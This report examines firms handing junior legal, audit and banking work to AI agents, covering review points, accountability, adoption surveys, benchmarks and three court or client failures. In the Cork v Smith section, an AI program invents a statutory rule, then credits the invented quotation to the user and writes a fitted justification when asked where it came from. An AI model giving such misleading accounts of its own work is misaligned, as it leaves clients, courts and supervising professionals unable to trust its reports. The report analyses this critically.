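# Delegating junior professional work to AI agents: task choice, human review and accountability to clients

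## What is handed over when an agent does a junior's work

Law firms, accounting firms, consultancies and investment banks sell professional work to clients who often cannot check it. A company that asks its lawyers whether it can leave a contract cannot easily test the answer. It acts on the advice because the firm takes responsibility for it, and the fee pays for that responsibility as much as for the hours of reading and writing.

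Junior staff do most of the reading and writing. The traditional firm is a pyramid, with a few partners at the top and thick layers of less experienced people below, according to The Irish Times' *Big Four firms post more job ads for AI specialists than auditors* (2026). Martina Farkas, now head of innovation at the law firm Linklaters in Germany, recalls in the Los Angeles Times' *AI shakes up big law, threatening the billable hour* (2026) that when she started out, she and her fellow associates went through thousands of contracts by hand before a merger. Junior analysts do the equivalent rote work in investment banks. The banks' future dealmakers often start in these jobs, which is one reason executives hesitate to cut them, according to the Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Hiring Dilemma*.

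A junior task is work that a firm normally gives to people in their first years on the job and that someone senior checks before anyone relies on it. The senior person reads the draft, sends it back with questions, corrects it and signs it. Firms don't expect a first-year associate to be right every time. The arrangement works because the senior person usually knows the subject better than the junior does, and often knows the junior's habits too, such as whether they are careless with dates or ask when unsure. Firms have begun to give some of these tasks to AI agents.

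### One question, answered two ways

In an invented but ordinary case, a manufacturer's supplier keeps delivering late, and the manufacturer asks its law firm whether it can end the supply contract. The contract allows this for a serious breach, but only after the supplier has had written notice and 30 days to fix it. A later amendment, saved in the same folder, extends the 30 days to 60.

Suppose first that a trainee works with a chat assistant, a language-model system that answers one request at a time and leaves every action to the user. The trainee opens the contract and the amendment, pastes in the relevant clauses and asks what counts as a serious breach. The assistant returns a summary with some cases. The trainee looks up the cases, asks two more questions, writes a memo and takes it to the partner. The assistant may have got the law wrong in any of its answers, but the trainee chose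 the documents and the questions and decided when to stop.

Now suppose the partner gives the whole job to an AI agent, a language-model system that uses tools to carry out a task of several steps with little or no instruction between them. The partner types one instruction and gives the agent access to the client's folder and a legal database. The agent draws up a plan, opens files, runs searches, reads judgments, drafts the advice and saves it. With access to email, it could send the advice too. At an event held by the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, Alexandra Lennox of the property-technology company Orbital compared a chatbot to a student answering a lecturer's questions, and an agentic system to one who plans the essay, writes it and uploads it to the right place. The SRA's *Agentic AI in legal services* reports her comparison.

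The second way of working saves the trainee an afternoon, but it hides many small choices. If the agent opens the contract and misses the amendment, every later step will be based on 30 days, and the finished memo will read as smoothly as a correct one. A trainee could make the same mistake, but the partner could then ask which documents the trainee had used. With an agent, someone has to check a log of its steps, if the firm has kept one.

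Definitions in this field vary, which matters when people count agents. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), defines agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". The research agent above fits that definition. The Law Society, the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales, uses a narrower one. Its page for *The future of agentic AI in legal practice* limits "agentic AI" to systems that set goals and pursue them without needing human instruction, and excludes "AI agents" from the term. An agent that starts work because a partner told it to would probably not qualify.

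### How close the work comes to the client

Client-facing work is anything a client receives or relies on, or that someone sends or does in the client's name. An agent's work can have four levels of closeness to this, and the missed amendment does more harm at each closer level.

| Degree of exposure | In the contract example | What the missed amendment costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal draft | The memo stays with the partner, who does her own research from it | Some of the partner's time |
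| Work reviewed before delivery | The partner checks the memo and sends it to the client | Nothing to the client if she spots the error; wrong advice under the firm's name if she does not |
| Message sent directly | The agent answers the client's email itself | The client has the wrong date, and the firm must notice and write again before the client acts |
| Action taken in the client's affairs | The agent sends the supplier a termination letter on day 31 | The client may now be the party in breach, and a correction may not undo that |

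Plenty of current use falls in the top half of the table. Investment bankers at JPMorgan and Citi use Felix, an agent from the start-up Rogo. Rogo's chief executive told the Hindustan Times that Felix produced a first draft of a 24-page deal presentation in 25 minutes, a task that would have taken people days. This is a vendor's claim about speed, and it doesn't show how much of the draft was kept.

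The second row has a review point, where work stops until a person has checked it, and the third row does not. Lawyers seem to feel this loss strongly. One of those quoted by Warren (2026), in *Agentic AI following GenAI’s growth trajectory in legal*, liked prompting a system and reviewing the result, but was uneasy about a machine "potentially acting on my behalf without that very concrete review". Clients, however, are pressing for less review. Legal Futures' *Clients demanding AI chatbots to “circumvent lawyers”* describes law firms trying to work out how a chatbot could serve clients without a qualified lawyer's oversight, and unsure whether the rules permit it. In wealth management, Morgan Stanley planned to begin testing in the summer of 2026 assistants that deal with clients at any hour, according to Almazora (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into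 digital coworkers*.

UBS has reached the bottom row, but only for transactions that the adviser and client have already agreed on. Its agents can then place the trades and complete the money transfers, according to Richard James, the bank's head of AI product, in a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail (2026).

The UBS case also shows why exposure and autonomy need separate names. An agent that moves a client's money on an adviser's instructions has little autonomy but a lot of exposure, while one that spends all night on an internal memo has a lot of autonomy but little exposure. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* sorts workflows by autonomy into human-led, agent-led with people in the loop, and fully agentic, and notes that fully agentic workflows often deal with clients directly. That may be so, but a firm can choose to limit them to internal work.

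In practice, the degree depends on the agent's authority, which is what the firm permits it to read, send, change or commit the firm to. Lockton's *Artificial Intelligence in focus*, written by an insurance broker for solicitors, describes a hypothetical agent that watches a transaction checklist, spots missing documents, drafts reminder emails and updates the plan for the matter. All of that work is internal. If the firm lets the same agent send its reminders to the client, the agent moves to the third row, though the task has barely changed. Lockton also notes that a firm can review a draft before using it, but that the risk changes once a system takes action.

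### Doing, supervising, being accountable, being liable

Delegation means giving another party a task and the authority to do it, while remaining answerable for the result. This section distinguishes four things that people conflate in ordinary speech.

In one version of the contract example, the partner reads the memo, misses the error and sends the advice. The client ends the contract on day 31 and the supplier sues. The agent did the task, and the partner supervised it by setting the instruction and checking the result. She is also accountable, which means she has to explain to the client what went wrong, put it right as far as possible and take the consequences, including any questions from her regulator. Liability is narrower than accountability. It is a legal obligation to compensate for loss, and in a case like this it would normally fall on the firm, backed by an insurer.

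The duties to check the work, answer to the client for it and pay for any loss don't always arise together or fall on the same person. If the client notices the amendment before sending any letter, there may be no loss to compensate, but the partner still owes an explanation and a corrected memo. A senior associate may do all the checking for a partner who signs. And a firm can owe damages for advice that none of its other partners ever saw.

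When an agent does a junior's work, it takes over the tasks, but people are still accountable for them. The SRA says that using AI does not transfer responsibility and that authorised people remain accountable for the legal services they provide. BNY, an American bank that gives its agents logins and human managers, has a similar position. In *Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026), its chief information officer, Leigh-Ann Russell, says that accountability always stays with the bank's people. The article reports that people think of agents as tools, interns, service providers, teammates or experts, and argues that human accountability is the same in all five cases.

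Still, replacing a junior with an agent removes someone who carried a little of the accountability. The partner can ask a junior why she stopped at the contract, and she has a career to lose, which gives her a reason to mention a doubt. An agent can produce an explanation on request, but it cannot bear a consequence. Its work also depends on people other than its user. McKinsey's accountability article separates the person who uses an agent, and owns its output, from those who build, train and tune it. If someone in the firm's technology team had set the research agent to open only files with "contract" in the name, the missed amendment would be partly that person's doing, and the partner might never learn of the setting. Bajina, in *Is the legal profession ready for agentic AI?*, warns that solicitors can end up answering for work they had no real means to oversee. Bajina is an executive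 at a legal-software company and has an interest in selling the remedy, but that does not make the concern wrong.

### How far firms have gone by late 2026

Two publications from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In McKinsey's August survey, 40 per cent of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent. According to Bajina, the Law Society's April report on agentic AI found no evidence that anyone was using it in legal practice. According to Tombs's (2026) fuller account, a review for a society of technology lawyers, the report found that what law firms describe as agentic is mostly generative AI supervised by a lawyer inside structured workflows such as document review and drafting, and it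 calls the marketing around agentic AI a "press release circus".

Both can be right. Tinkoff and colleagues questioned 1,719 people across all industries in May and June, and an organisation counts towards the 40 per cent if it is scaling agents in any function. A bank whose only agents sort help-desk tickets would count. The shares for individual functions are small. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists the highest as 12 per cent of all respondents for IT, 11 per cent for knowledge management and 10 per cent for software engineering. The Law Society looked at one profession and used a stricter definition, and some of the supervised workflows it excluded would probably count as agents under McKinsey's.

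A 2026 survey by Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers, produced a figure in between. Furman's *Law Firms and Legal Departments Dip Toes Into Agentic AI* reports that 15 per cent of the more than 1,500 professional organisations surveyed already used agentic AI and nearly a third had no plans to. For legal firms, Warren gives a figure under 20 per cent, with half planning or considering it. That is probably the best guide to the legal profession, though respondents decided for themselves what counted as agentic. Use of AI of any kind is far more common. The Law Society Gazette's *AI is mainstream in law* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten legal professionals in a survey for a legal-technology company said they used it, usually without their clients' knowledge.

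Banks seem to have gone further, though they may only talk about it more. BNY had more than 130 "digital employees" in production, according to Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward*, up from 70 less than a year before. InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* reports that Goldman Sachs has worked with the AI developer Anthropic on agents for trade accounting and for vetting and onboarding clients. A KPMG survey cited by Almazora found that 51 per cent of banks were piloting agents. Morgan Stanley told Reuters that its agents would have no autonomy over portfolio decisions.

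The accounting firm EY has built agents into the platform that its 130,000 audit staff use on 160,000 engagements, and expects them to support every stage of an audit by 2028, according to The Paypers' *EY rolls out agentic AI in global and MENA audit practice*. Those totals describe the platform's reach and don't show how much of the audit work the agents do on a typical engagement.

The most recent case, from November 2026, is more concrete. KPMG tested AI agents against its human accountants on an audit, as Kobie (2026) reports in *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*. The agents worked alongside human staff on the accounts of a real company from the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized companies listed in London. According to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026), KPMG believes the agents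 asked better questions than its own accountants about parts of the client's finances and examined some issues in more depth. The newspaper adds that people had to intervene. KPMG assessed the pilot itself, on a single client, and its head of audit still considers people essential to the process, according to Ingham (2026) in *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans*.

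## Three failures traced from the task to the client

KPMG assessed its own pilot, so outsiders know only what KPMG chose to tell them. Failures can leave better evidence, because a judge, an opponent or a client can make a firm explain itself. In 2025 and 2026, this happened to the British law firm Pinsent Masons, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, and the Australian arm of the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte. All three had sent out work containing fabrications (often called hallucinations), which are invented quotations, citations or other content presented as fact.

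In these three failures, people asked AI tools for research, drafts or formatting, and people sent out the results. As far as anyone has disclosed, no autonomous agent did any of the work. But firms are now giving agents the same sort of work, and they usually count on a qualified person to check it before it goes out, as the firms in these cases did.

### Cork v Smith: a rule that did not exist

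The best-documented failure comes from a High Court case in London, *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026). The judge reconstructed it from Pinsent Masons' witness statements, the firm's internal messages and 59 pages of a junior solicitor's chats with an AI program the firm was piloting. Nobody cross-examined the witnesses and the junior gave no statement, so the judge described events as the documents showed them and made no final findings of fact.

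The task was a routine court application. An insolvency practitioner, Mark Smith, was moving to a new firm, and his cases had to go to someone else. A court can transfer them all in a single "block transfer order". Nobody opposes these applications, and a judge almost always decides them on paper. Pinsent Masons, acting for the applicants, also asked the court to grant Smith's "release", which frees an office-holder from liability for their conduct in the role. The law clearly allows the court to do this in administrations, one kind of insolvency. In voluntary liquidations, another kind, the Insolvency Act requires a liquidator removed by the court to apply to the Secretary of State. So on 20 March 2026 the judge asked, through the court office, what power the court had to order release.

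The junior, a recently qualified solicitor whom the judgment calls Lawyer A, put the question to the AI program. An early answer relied on rule 12.39 of the Insolvency Rules, which is about inspecting court files. The junior then asked about rule 12.37, the one named on the application. The program's output presented this rule as a better basis and included a paragraph (5) that expressly covered release. The real paragraph (5) only deals with who may apply when an outgoing office-holder is an administrator. The junior also asked about sections 173 and 174 of the Act, and the answer was wrong about both. It described section 173 as covering compulsory liquidation, when it covers voluntary liquidation.

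Finally the junior asked for the exact words of rule 12.37(5). The program produced a passage in convincing statutory language, with two lettered parts, the first being "the release of the outgoing officeholder". Below the passage it added a note that the wording might not be exact and should be checked on legislation.gov.uk, the government's free database, before being relied on in court.

Mullen rightly emphasizes this warning and the later ones, since checking the website would have settled the matter. But the warning was also misleading. According to it, the substance of the rule was as described and only the exact wording was in doubt. Someone who believed that would expect a word or two to be wrong, and might decide that checking could wait. The judge's criticism still holds, because the junior had by then received several wrong answers and had checked none of them against the statute.

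The error would have been easiest to stop at this point, when only one person had seen the invented text and checking it would have taken a few minutes. Instead, the junior emailed it the same day to Samantha Poulton, a senior associate, as the answer to the judge's question. The email did not mention AI or the warning. Poulton had once searched the Insolvency Act for such a power and found nothing. She thought the junior had found something she had missed, which seemed plausible because courts had granted release in other cases. She asked for a letter setting out the rule and did not look it up.

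The junior came back from holiday on 30 March and had the program draft the letter and an email to the client. The firm's messages and the chat log record the next three hours.

| Time on 30 March | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Just after noon | The junior sends both drafts to Poulton and to Steven Cottee, the partner responsible |
| 1.10pm | Cottee replies that they look "good to go", having taken the quoted rule at face value |
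| 2.10pm | Poulton says the letter is "fine" after a cursory look, because Cottee has already checked it |
| 2.27pm | The junior asks the program again for the exact rule, and gets the same text with another warning |
| Over the next few minutes | The program tries to look the rule up and fails. When the junior asks where the quotation came from, it points to the junior's own earlier message. The junior calls the text a paraphrase |
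| 2.42pm | The program's last answer strongly recommends finding and quoting the real wording |
| 2.51pm | The junior sends the letter to the court |

Before sending the letter, the junior removed the quotation marks from the passage but kept the italics and the introductory words "provides as follows". Both supervisors had already approved the letter, and neither knew about this change or the last round of warnings. If the change reflected doubts, the junior had them after the review and did not pass them on.

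Either supervisor could have stopped the letter by looking up the rule, and Cottee, a solicitor for over 25 years, accepted that he should have done so. Each relied on someone else's check, and neither knew AI had been involved. Poulton said she had not heard of AI hallucinations at the time. The firm's policy, quoted in Mullen, required a qualified person to check all client work produced with AI. The High Court had also held, in the Ayinde case in 2025, that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources.

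The judge, who looked at that chapter of the rules from time to time, was surprised by the rule and checked it after the Easter break. The judge opened legislation.gov.uk, then a practitioners' textbook, then searched the rules for the quoted phrases, and suspected AI straight away. The discovery was partly luck, because an uncontested application has no opponent to object, and a judge who knew the chapter less well might have made the order.

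### The second letter

On 14 April the court office told Pinsent Masons that the words did not exist and asked where they had come from. A true answer would have been short, but the one the firm gave did more damage than the original mistake.

The junior went back to the AI program, which first attributed the quotation, again wrongly, to paragraph (8) of the rule. Its answers improved as soon as the junior pasted in the whole of rule 12.37. The program now found that the words appeared nowhere in the rule, and recommended admitting this to the court and withdrawing the claim. A later draft included an unreserved apology. The junior asked the program to remove the apology and explain in the letter why the firm had cited paragraph (5). The program supplied a reason, although the firm had cited that paragraph only because the program had made it up.

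Meanwhile Poulton messaged the junior to ask where the text had come from, and said that if it was a summary, the letter needed to explain this. The junior replied that it was. Poulton then suggested telling the court that the passage was a conclusion drawn from "X Y and Z", with an apology for the confusion. She seems to have assumed that there had been real research and that the junior could fill in what X, Y and Z were. The junior pasted her message into the chat word for word, and the program supplied three paragraphs of rule 12.37 in their place. Its output also included advice to make sure that this section matched how the lawyers had actually arrived at the wording.

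Poulton did look up the provisions this letter cited, and they existed. But its account of how the firm had written the first letter was false, and she could not have found that out by checking statutes. She needed to question the junior properly or read the chat log. In her witness statement she accepted that she should have stepped back, talked to the junior about what had happened and taken the matter to someone more senior. Nobody asked Cottee to approve the second letter before it went out.

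The judge could not accept the explanation and ordered the lawyers to file witness statements. The hearing was on 18 May, and Mullen gave judgment four days later.

Pinsent Masons referred itself to the SRA, the solicitors' regulator, and agreed to pay the extra costs its former clients had incurred because of the court's query, including the cost of new solicitors. The judgment served as a public reprimand of the firm, Cottee and Poulton. The judge accepted that neither Cottee nor Poulton had meant to mislead the court, but saw at least a prima facie breach of their duties not to mislead it and not to waste its time. The judge left it to the SRA to decide whether they had broken its rules.

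The junior remained anonymous. Mullen called their conduct "very troubling" and considered contempt of court proceedings, but thought the documents could well show a serious lack of care and judgement rather than dishonesty. Given the junior's inexperience and the limited harm, contempt proceedings would have been disproportionate. After the hearing, the junior wrote to the SRA to confirm that they were Lawyer A.

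The judge pointed out that the clients were blameless. They got their block transfer order on 8 May, on slightly different terms and after some delay. The failure was small in money and time. The judge suggested that if the firm had given the real reason and apologised, it might have had to pay only the costs of the first letter.

A harsher case supports the view that the second document matters more. Mondaq's *AI Hallucinations Reach The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal* describes a lawyer, Mr Kumar, who filed false citations in his own disciplinary case and then used AI to write the correction, which contained more false material. The tribunal struck him off. He also had a criminal conviction, but the tribunal confirmed that it would have struck him off for his use of AI alone. It gave great weight to his repeating the misconduct after the regulator had pointed out the errors.

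UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) calls Cork v Smith an unfortunate case of delegation that ended with an AI system. This fairly describes the research, which the partner left to the senior associate, who left it to the junior, who left it to the program. None of them consulted the source. The judge noted that Cottee and Poulton remained answerable for what the junior had done.

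### Sullivan & Cromwell: errors that an opponent found

Sullivan & Cromwell's mistakes reached a court where the other side had good reason to look for them. The firm represented liquidators from the British Virgin Islands, appointed over Prince Global Holdings, which belongs to the Prince Group, whose owner faces fraud charges in the United States. The liquidators needed an American bankruptcy court to recognise their authority, and on 9 April 2026 the firm filed an emergency motion for temporary protection until it ruled.

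Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing law firm, checked the citations. According to City AM's *Elite law firm apologises for AI ‘hallucinations’ in bankruptcy case*, the firm told the court that the motion quoted words from the US Bankruptcy Code that were not in the relevant chapter, and misquoted or misidentified several decisions. Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026) adds that one of the cited cases did not exist.

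Andrew Dietderich, co-head of the firm's restructuring practice, learned of the problem on the evening of Thursday 16 April and wrote to the judge that Saturday. In the letter, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted that the motion contained AI hallucinations and attached a schedule of corrections with 42 entries across six documents. Only 21 of the entries concern the motion, and the firm put some of those down wholly or partly to human error. It did not believe that AI had caused any of the mistakes in the other five documents. One entry can cover several corrections, so the motion may have contained more than 21 mistakes.

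The errors in the motion varied in seriousness. Many were wrong page numbers. The motion cited a decision called *Soundview Elite* with the wrong volume, page and year. One correction appears to remove a clause that quoted section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code as allowing relief "on an ex parte basis", meaning without notice to the other side. If so, this was the same kind of error as in Cork v Smith, a statutory quotation that supported exactly what the lawyers were asking for.

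Outsiders cannot easily tell the human errors from the AI ones. In one of the supporting declarations, the firm corrected the subtitles of two reports on forced labour in scam compounds, one from the United Nations and one from Amnesty International. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) treats these as ordinary human slips in citation style, as does the firm. But a language model might also produce the right title with a plausible but wrong subtitle, and the schedule does not show which happened here.

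The firm had two safeguards that should have stopped the fabrications before 9 April. The first was that lawyers using AI had to check its output. The instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything" appeared in the office manual and in two training modules that everyone had to complete before using the tools. Dietderich wrote that these rules were not followed. The second was a review of legal citations in all the firm's filings, whether or not AI had helped to write them, and it missed the errors too. Opening each cited authority just before filing and comparing it with the motion would have caught the invented quotations. Boies Schiller, working from outside the firm, made much the same check within about a week.

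If the firm is right about which errors came from people, the citation review was already missing mistakes in documents without AI errors. Most of those mistakes were minor, such as a wrong paragraph number. An invented quotation is much worse, but a reviewer finds both by checking the source. The firm may have relied on a review that worked less well than it believed, and the AI errors made this obvious.

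Nobody outside the firm can say who should have caught the errors. The firm has not disclosed which lawyers were responsible, according to Legal Cheek, and Dietderich's letter does not name the AI tool or describe how the lawyers used it. So it is also unclear whether a junior typed questions into a chat window, as at Pinsent Masons, or whether more of the process was automated. Above the Law makes the same point and argues that people edit the result less carefully as a tool takes over more steps, which is a reasonable worry but one this case can't confirm.

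Dietderich took responsibility, filed a corrected motion, and phoned Boies Schiller to thank them and apologise. He did not say whether the liquidators would pay for the extra work. Above the Law argued that the clients had lost a couple of weeks. Their case survived, though, and by 9 June the judge had said he would recognise the foreign insolvency proceeding (Zigterman, 2026, *Judge Indicates OK For Prince Global Liquidators' Ch. 15 Bid*).

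### Deloitte Australia: errors added at the end

Deloitte's failure occurred in a report that the Australian government had paid for and published, not in court. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, the system for penalising people who don't meet the conditions of their benefits. Deloitte was to test whether the system's IT matched the law and the department's policies. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

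The final report, dated 4 July 2025, was 237 pages long. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, told journalists that it was full of fabricated references. Fortune (2025) reported that the report cited nonexistent academic papers and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. On 22 August, the *Australian Financial Review* asked Deloitte about four suspicious sources, two of them books attributed to the same academic. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI* show that the newspaper sent more questions five days later, about court cases.

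Deloitte's letter to Australia's Department of Finance on 2 September shows how the errors got in. In it, Deloitte (2025) described two separate uses of AI. The first was a set of tools based on ChatGPT for analysing the computer code behind the compliance system. The client department had agreed to these tools and hosted them itself. The second came after the review, when the team was preparing the documents for publication and used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house assistant, to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format citations" in line with a style guide.

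Deloitte's investigation found that AI tools had introduced the citation errors. The second use seems the likely source, though the letter does not trace each error to a particular prompt. Formatting references can turn into completing them, which is riskier. If a draft footnote gives only an author and a subject, the tool has to get the title, publisher and year from somewhere, and a language model can invent all three. A firm sorting tasks by risk would probably still put formatting references near the bottom. Shortening the case summary carries a similar risk of invention, and may explain the false quotation from the judgment.

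A simple check would have worked here. The team had given the tool its complete list of sources along with the draft citations. Anyone could have compared the finished footnotes with that list and marked every work that wasn't on it, without knowing any welfare law. If the list really was complete, this would have exposed each invented book and article before the report went out. The check had to come after the formatting, because the formatting changed the footnotes.

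Deloitte gave two accounts of how it checked the AI output. In September it told the Department of Finance that staff had reviewed the output, in line with their training, and had corrected some errors but missed others. In an apology to the client department on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both accounts could be true if staff reviewed the output but not in the way the firm's rules required. But they point to different remedies, because the September account suggests that the review was too weak and the October one suggests that staff skipped a step.

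The department said Deloitte had "confirmed some footnotes and references were incorrect", as quoted by Fortune. The firm refunded a little over A$97,000, about 22 per cent of the original contract value, based on figures CFO Dive obtained from a department spokesperson and government procurement records. Deloitte had already told the Department of Finance that it did not consider the errors serious enough to have a material adverse effect under its agreement with the government.

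A corrected report appeared on 3 October, the Friday before a long weekend, with more than a dozen errors removed, according to Region. In an update note in the main report's companion, *Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte said it had fixed citations and reference-list entries and clarified some passages, without affecting the findings or recommendations. This may well be true, since the team had finished its review, which was mostly about code and policy, before it used AI to complete the citations. But this is Deloitte's judgement of its own work, and a client that has just found invented sources has less reason to accept it. The report then needed correcting again, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced it with a third version on 3 February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

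### If an agent had done the work

A good agent might have avoided some of these errors. The program at Pinsent Masons tried and failed to look up rule 12.37, then kept repeating the quotation it had invented. Once the junior pasted in the real text, the program identified the quotation as false. An agent that could open legislation.gov.uk could have read the rule before drafting. But access to sources doesn't prevent every error. The agent in the supply-contract example had the client's whole folder and still missed the amendment.

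An agent might also have passed on the warnings. In Cork v Smith the program warned repeatedly, but only the junior saw the warnings and told nobody. If the partner had given the job directly to an agent, the warning could have appeared right beside the draft letter, or just as easily in the middle of a long log that ended with a clean letter. Where it appeared would depend on how the firm set up its review point. A reviewer who saw only the finished document would miss the warning, as Cottee did.

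The second letter is the most worrying part for anyone planning to use agents. When the junior asked where the quotation had come from, the program misleadingly attributed it to the junior, who had typed the words into a later instruction, but only after the program had invented them. When the junior asked for a reason for citing the rule, the program wrote one. A partner who asks an agent why it relied on a certain clause may get the same kind of explanation, written to fit the question. Mullen could work out what had happened because the firm had kept the chats and handed them over. For an agent, the equivalent is an automatic record of which files it opened and what it found in them, which is better evidence than anything the agent writes afterwards about its work.

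These cases don't give an error rate for chat assistants or agents, since they are known only because they went wrong in public. Above the Law mentions a database by the researcher Damien Charlotin with over a thousand AI hallucination cases, but it also counts only failures, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents went to courts without trouble. This selection also makes human review look worse than it is. Deloitte's staff corrected some of the AI's errors before the report went out, and if they had found the rest, newspapers would not have covered it.

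## How reliably agents do junior professional work

Estimating how often an agent gets junior tasks right requires giving it many such tasks and grading every result, including routine successes. Researchers call a fixed set of tasks with a grading method a benchmark. Older benchmarks for language models often resembled exams, but several newer ones use the kind of work professionals sell. Scores on these newer benchmarks rose steeply during 2026.

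### Tests made from professional work

The broadest of these tests is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from the AI developer OpenAI. OpenAI recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, to turn their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product that an expert made in response. The work takes an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the 1,320 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's product with the human one without knowing which was which. The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6 per cent of comparisons.

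Matching an experienced professional is a high bar for a junior task, but it doesn't mean that the work is correct. Graders could also reward structure, style and layout, and Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance. Two experts judging the same pair of outputs agreed only 71 per cent of the time. A memo with the wrong notice period could win on presentation if the grader also missed the amendment. GDPval's tasks are also easier than the same work in an office, because the prompt supplies the full context. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context.

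By November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 88.3 per cent on 213 public GDPval tasks. Mercor recruits professionals to write AI tests and also sells training data. It may not have graded the tasks as OpenAI did, so comparing its score with OpenAI's is not a reliable way to measure progress. When Mercor added 132 tasks of its own, the same model's score fell to 75.8 per cent. The new tasks may be harder, or developers may have trained their models on the public ones. Either way, I would be wary of using the 88 per cent score to predict how well the model will handle a client's new problem.

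Mercor's main test, *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a junior's daily work. Teams of former bankers, consultants and lawyers acted out client projects for five to ten days, with one person playing the client. The emails, spreadsheets and slides they produced became "worlds" averaging 166 files each. The agent gets a short instruction and has to find what it needs in those files. Each task would take a professional one to two hours. Experts set roughly four criteria for each task, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. A language model grades the work, and in a check it agreed with human graders on 98.5 per cent of the criteria.

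In January 2026 the best agent passed 24.0 per cent of the tasks in Mercor's APEX-Agents test. In July the leader reached 43.5 per cent (Mercor, *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*). Mercor then cut the test to 240 tasks and cleared up ambiguities. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) reported 68.6 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 on the new version in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, and by November Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 84.2 per cent, apparently on the same measure. Agents have clearly improved, but by less than the rise from 24 to 84 per cent suggests. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that the clearer tasks raised scores, and the original tasks and their answers are public, which may also have raised them.

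*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives much lower figures. The index, built at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, contains 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, while The Decoder and the newsletter Import AI (2026) give 16.1. Many of the projects involve architecture, 3D design, video or audio, so the result is weak evidence about legal memos, but it does show that a good score in one field can be a poor predictor of performance in another.

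Even within law, agents' scores depend heavily on the test. Harvey, a legal AI company, worked with practising lawyers on a benchmark of 1,749 tasks that grades finished documents such as memos and marked-up contracts. Gemini 4 Argon has the top score, 27.4 per cent, but it scores 82.4 per cent on APEX-Agents. One likely reason is that most APEX-Agents tasks require a short message, which has fewer places to go wrong than a full memo. Only 58 of the original 480 tasks required the agent to create or edit a file, and agents did worse on those.

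| Test | What counts as success | An earlier score | Best score found for late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval | Expert prefers the model's work or calls it a tie | 47.6% (2025) | 88.3% (Mercor's run, perhaps graded differently) |
| APEX-Agents | Agent meets every criterion | 24.0% (January 2026) | 84.2% (revised tasks) |
| Remote Labor Index | Work at least as good as a paid professional's | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
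| APEX-Accounting | Average share of criteria met | 56.4% (July 2026) | 71.5% (fewer tasks) |
| Harvey LAB | Graded on finished legal documents | 9.4% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 27.4% |

The earlier Harvey score comes from Mercor's *Harvey LAB*. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index for the research institute Epoch AI. They expect agents to become more useful as scores rise, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that an agent could do the whole job. A trainee on the supply contract might have to ring the client to find out whether anyone signed the amendment, and GDPval includes no communication between people.

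### Why an average does not settle delegation

An average score can hide how often an agent fails to complete a task, because it includes partial credit. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of professional workflows from 55 sub-industries, the leading agent scores 77.4 per cent on average but fully passes only 45.9 per cent of the tasks. The full-pass rate matters to clients because a reconciliation that is three-quarters correct still gives the wrong balance.

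Average scores also hide inconsistency. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, tested nine models on 160 tasks that accountants do when closing a company's books at month-end. Claude Fable 5 had the highest average, meeting 56.4 per cent of the criteria. Each model tried each task eight times, and the most consistent, GPT-5.6 Sol, met every criterion in all eight attempts on only 2.6 per cent of the tasks, or about four. By November the top average had risen to 71.5 per cent on a reduced set of 100 tasks, but according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the best models still fully completed only a small share on the first try.

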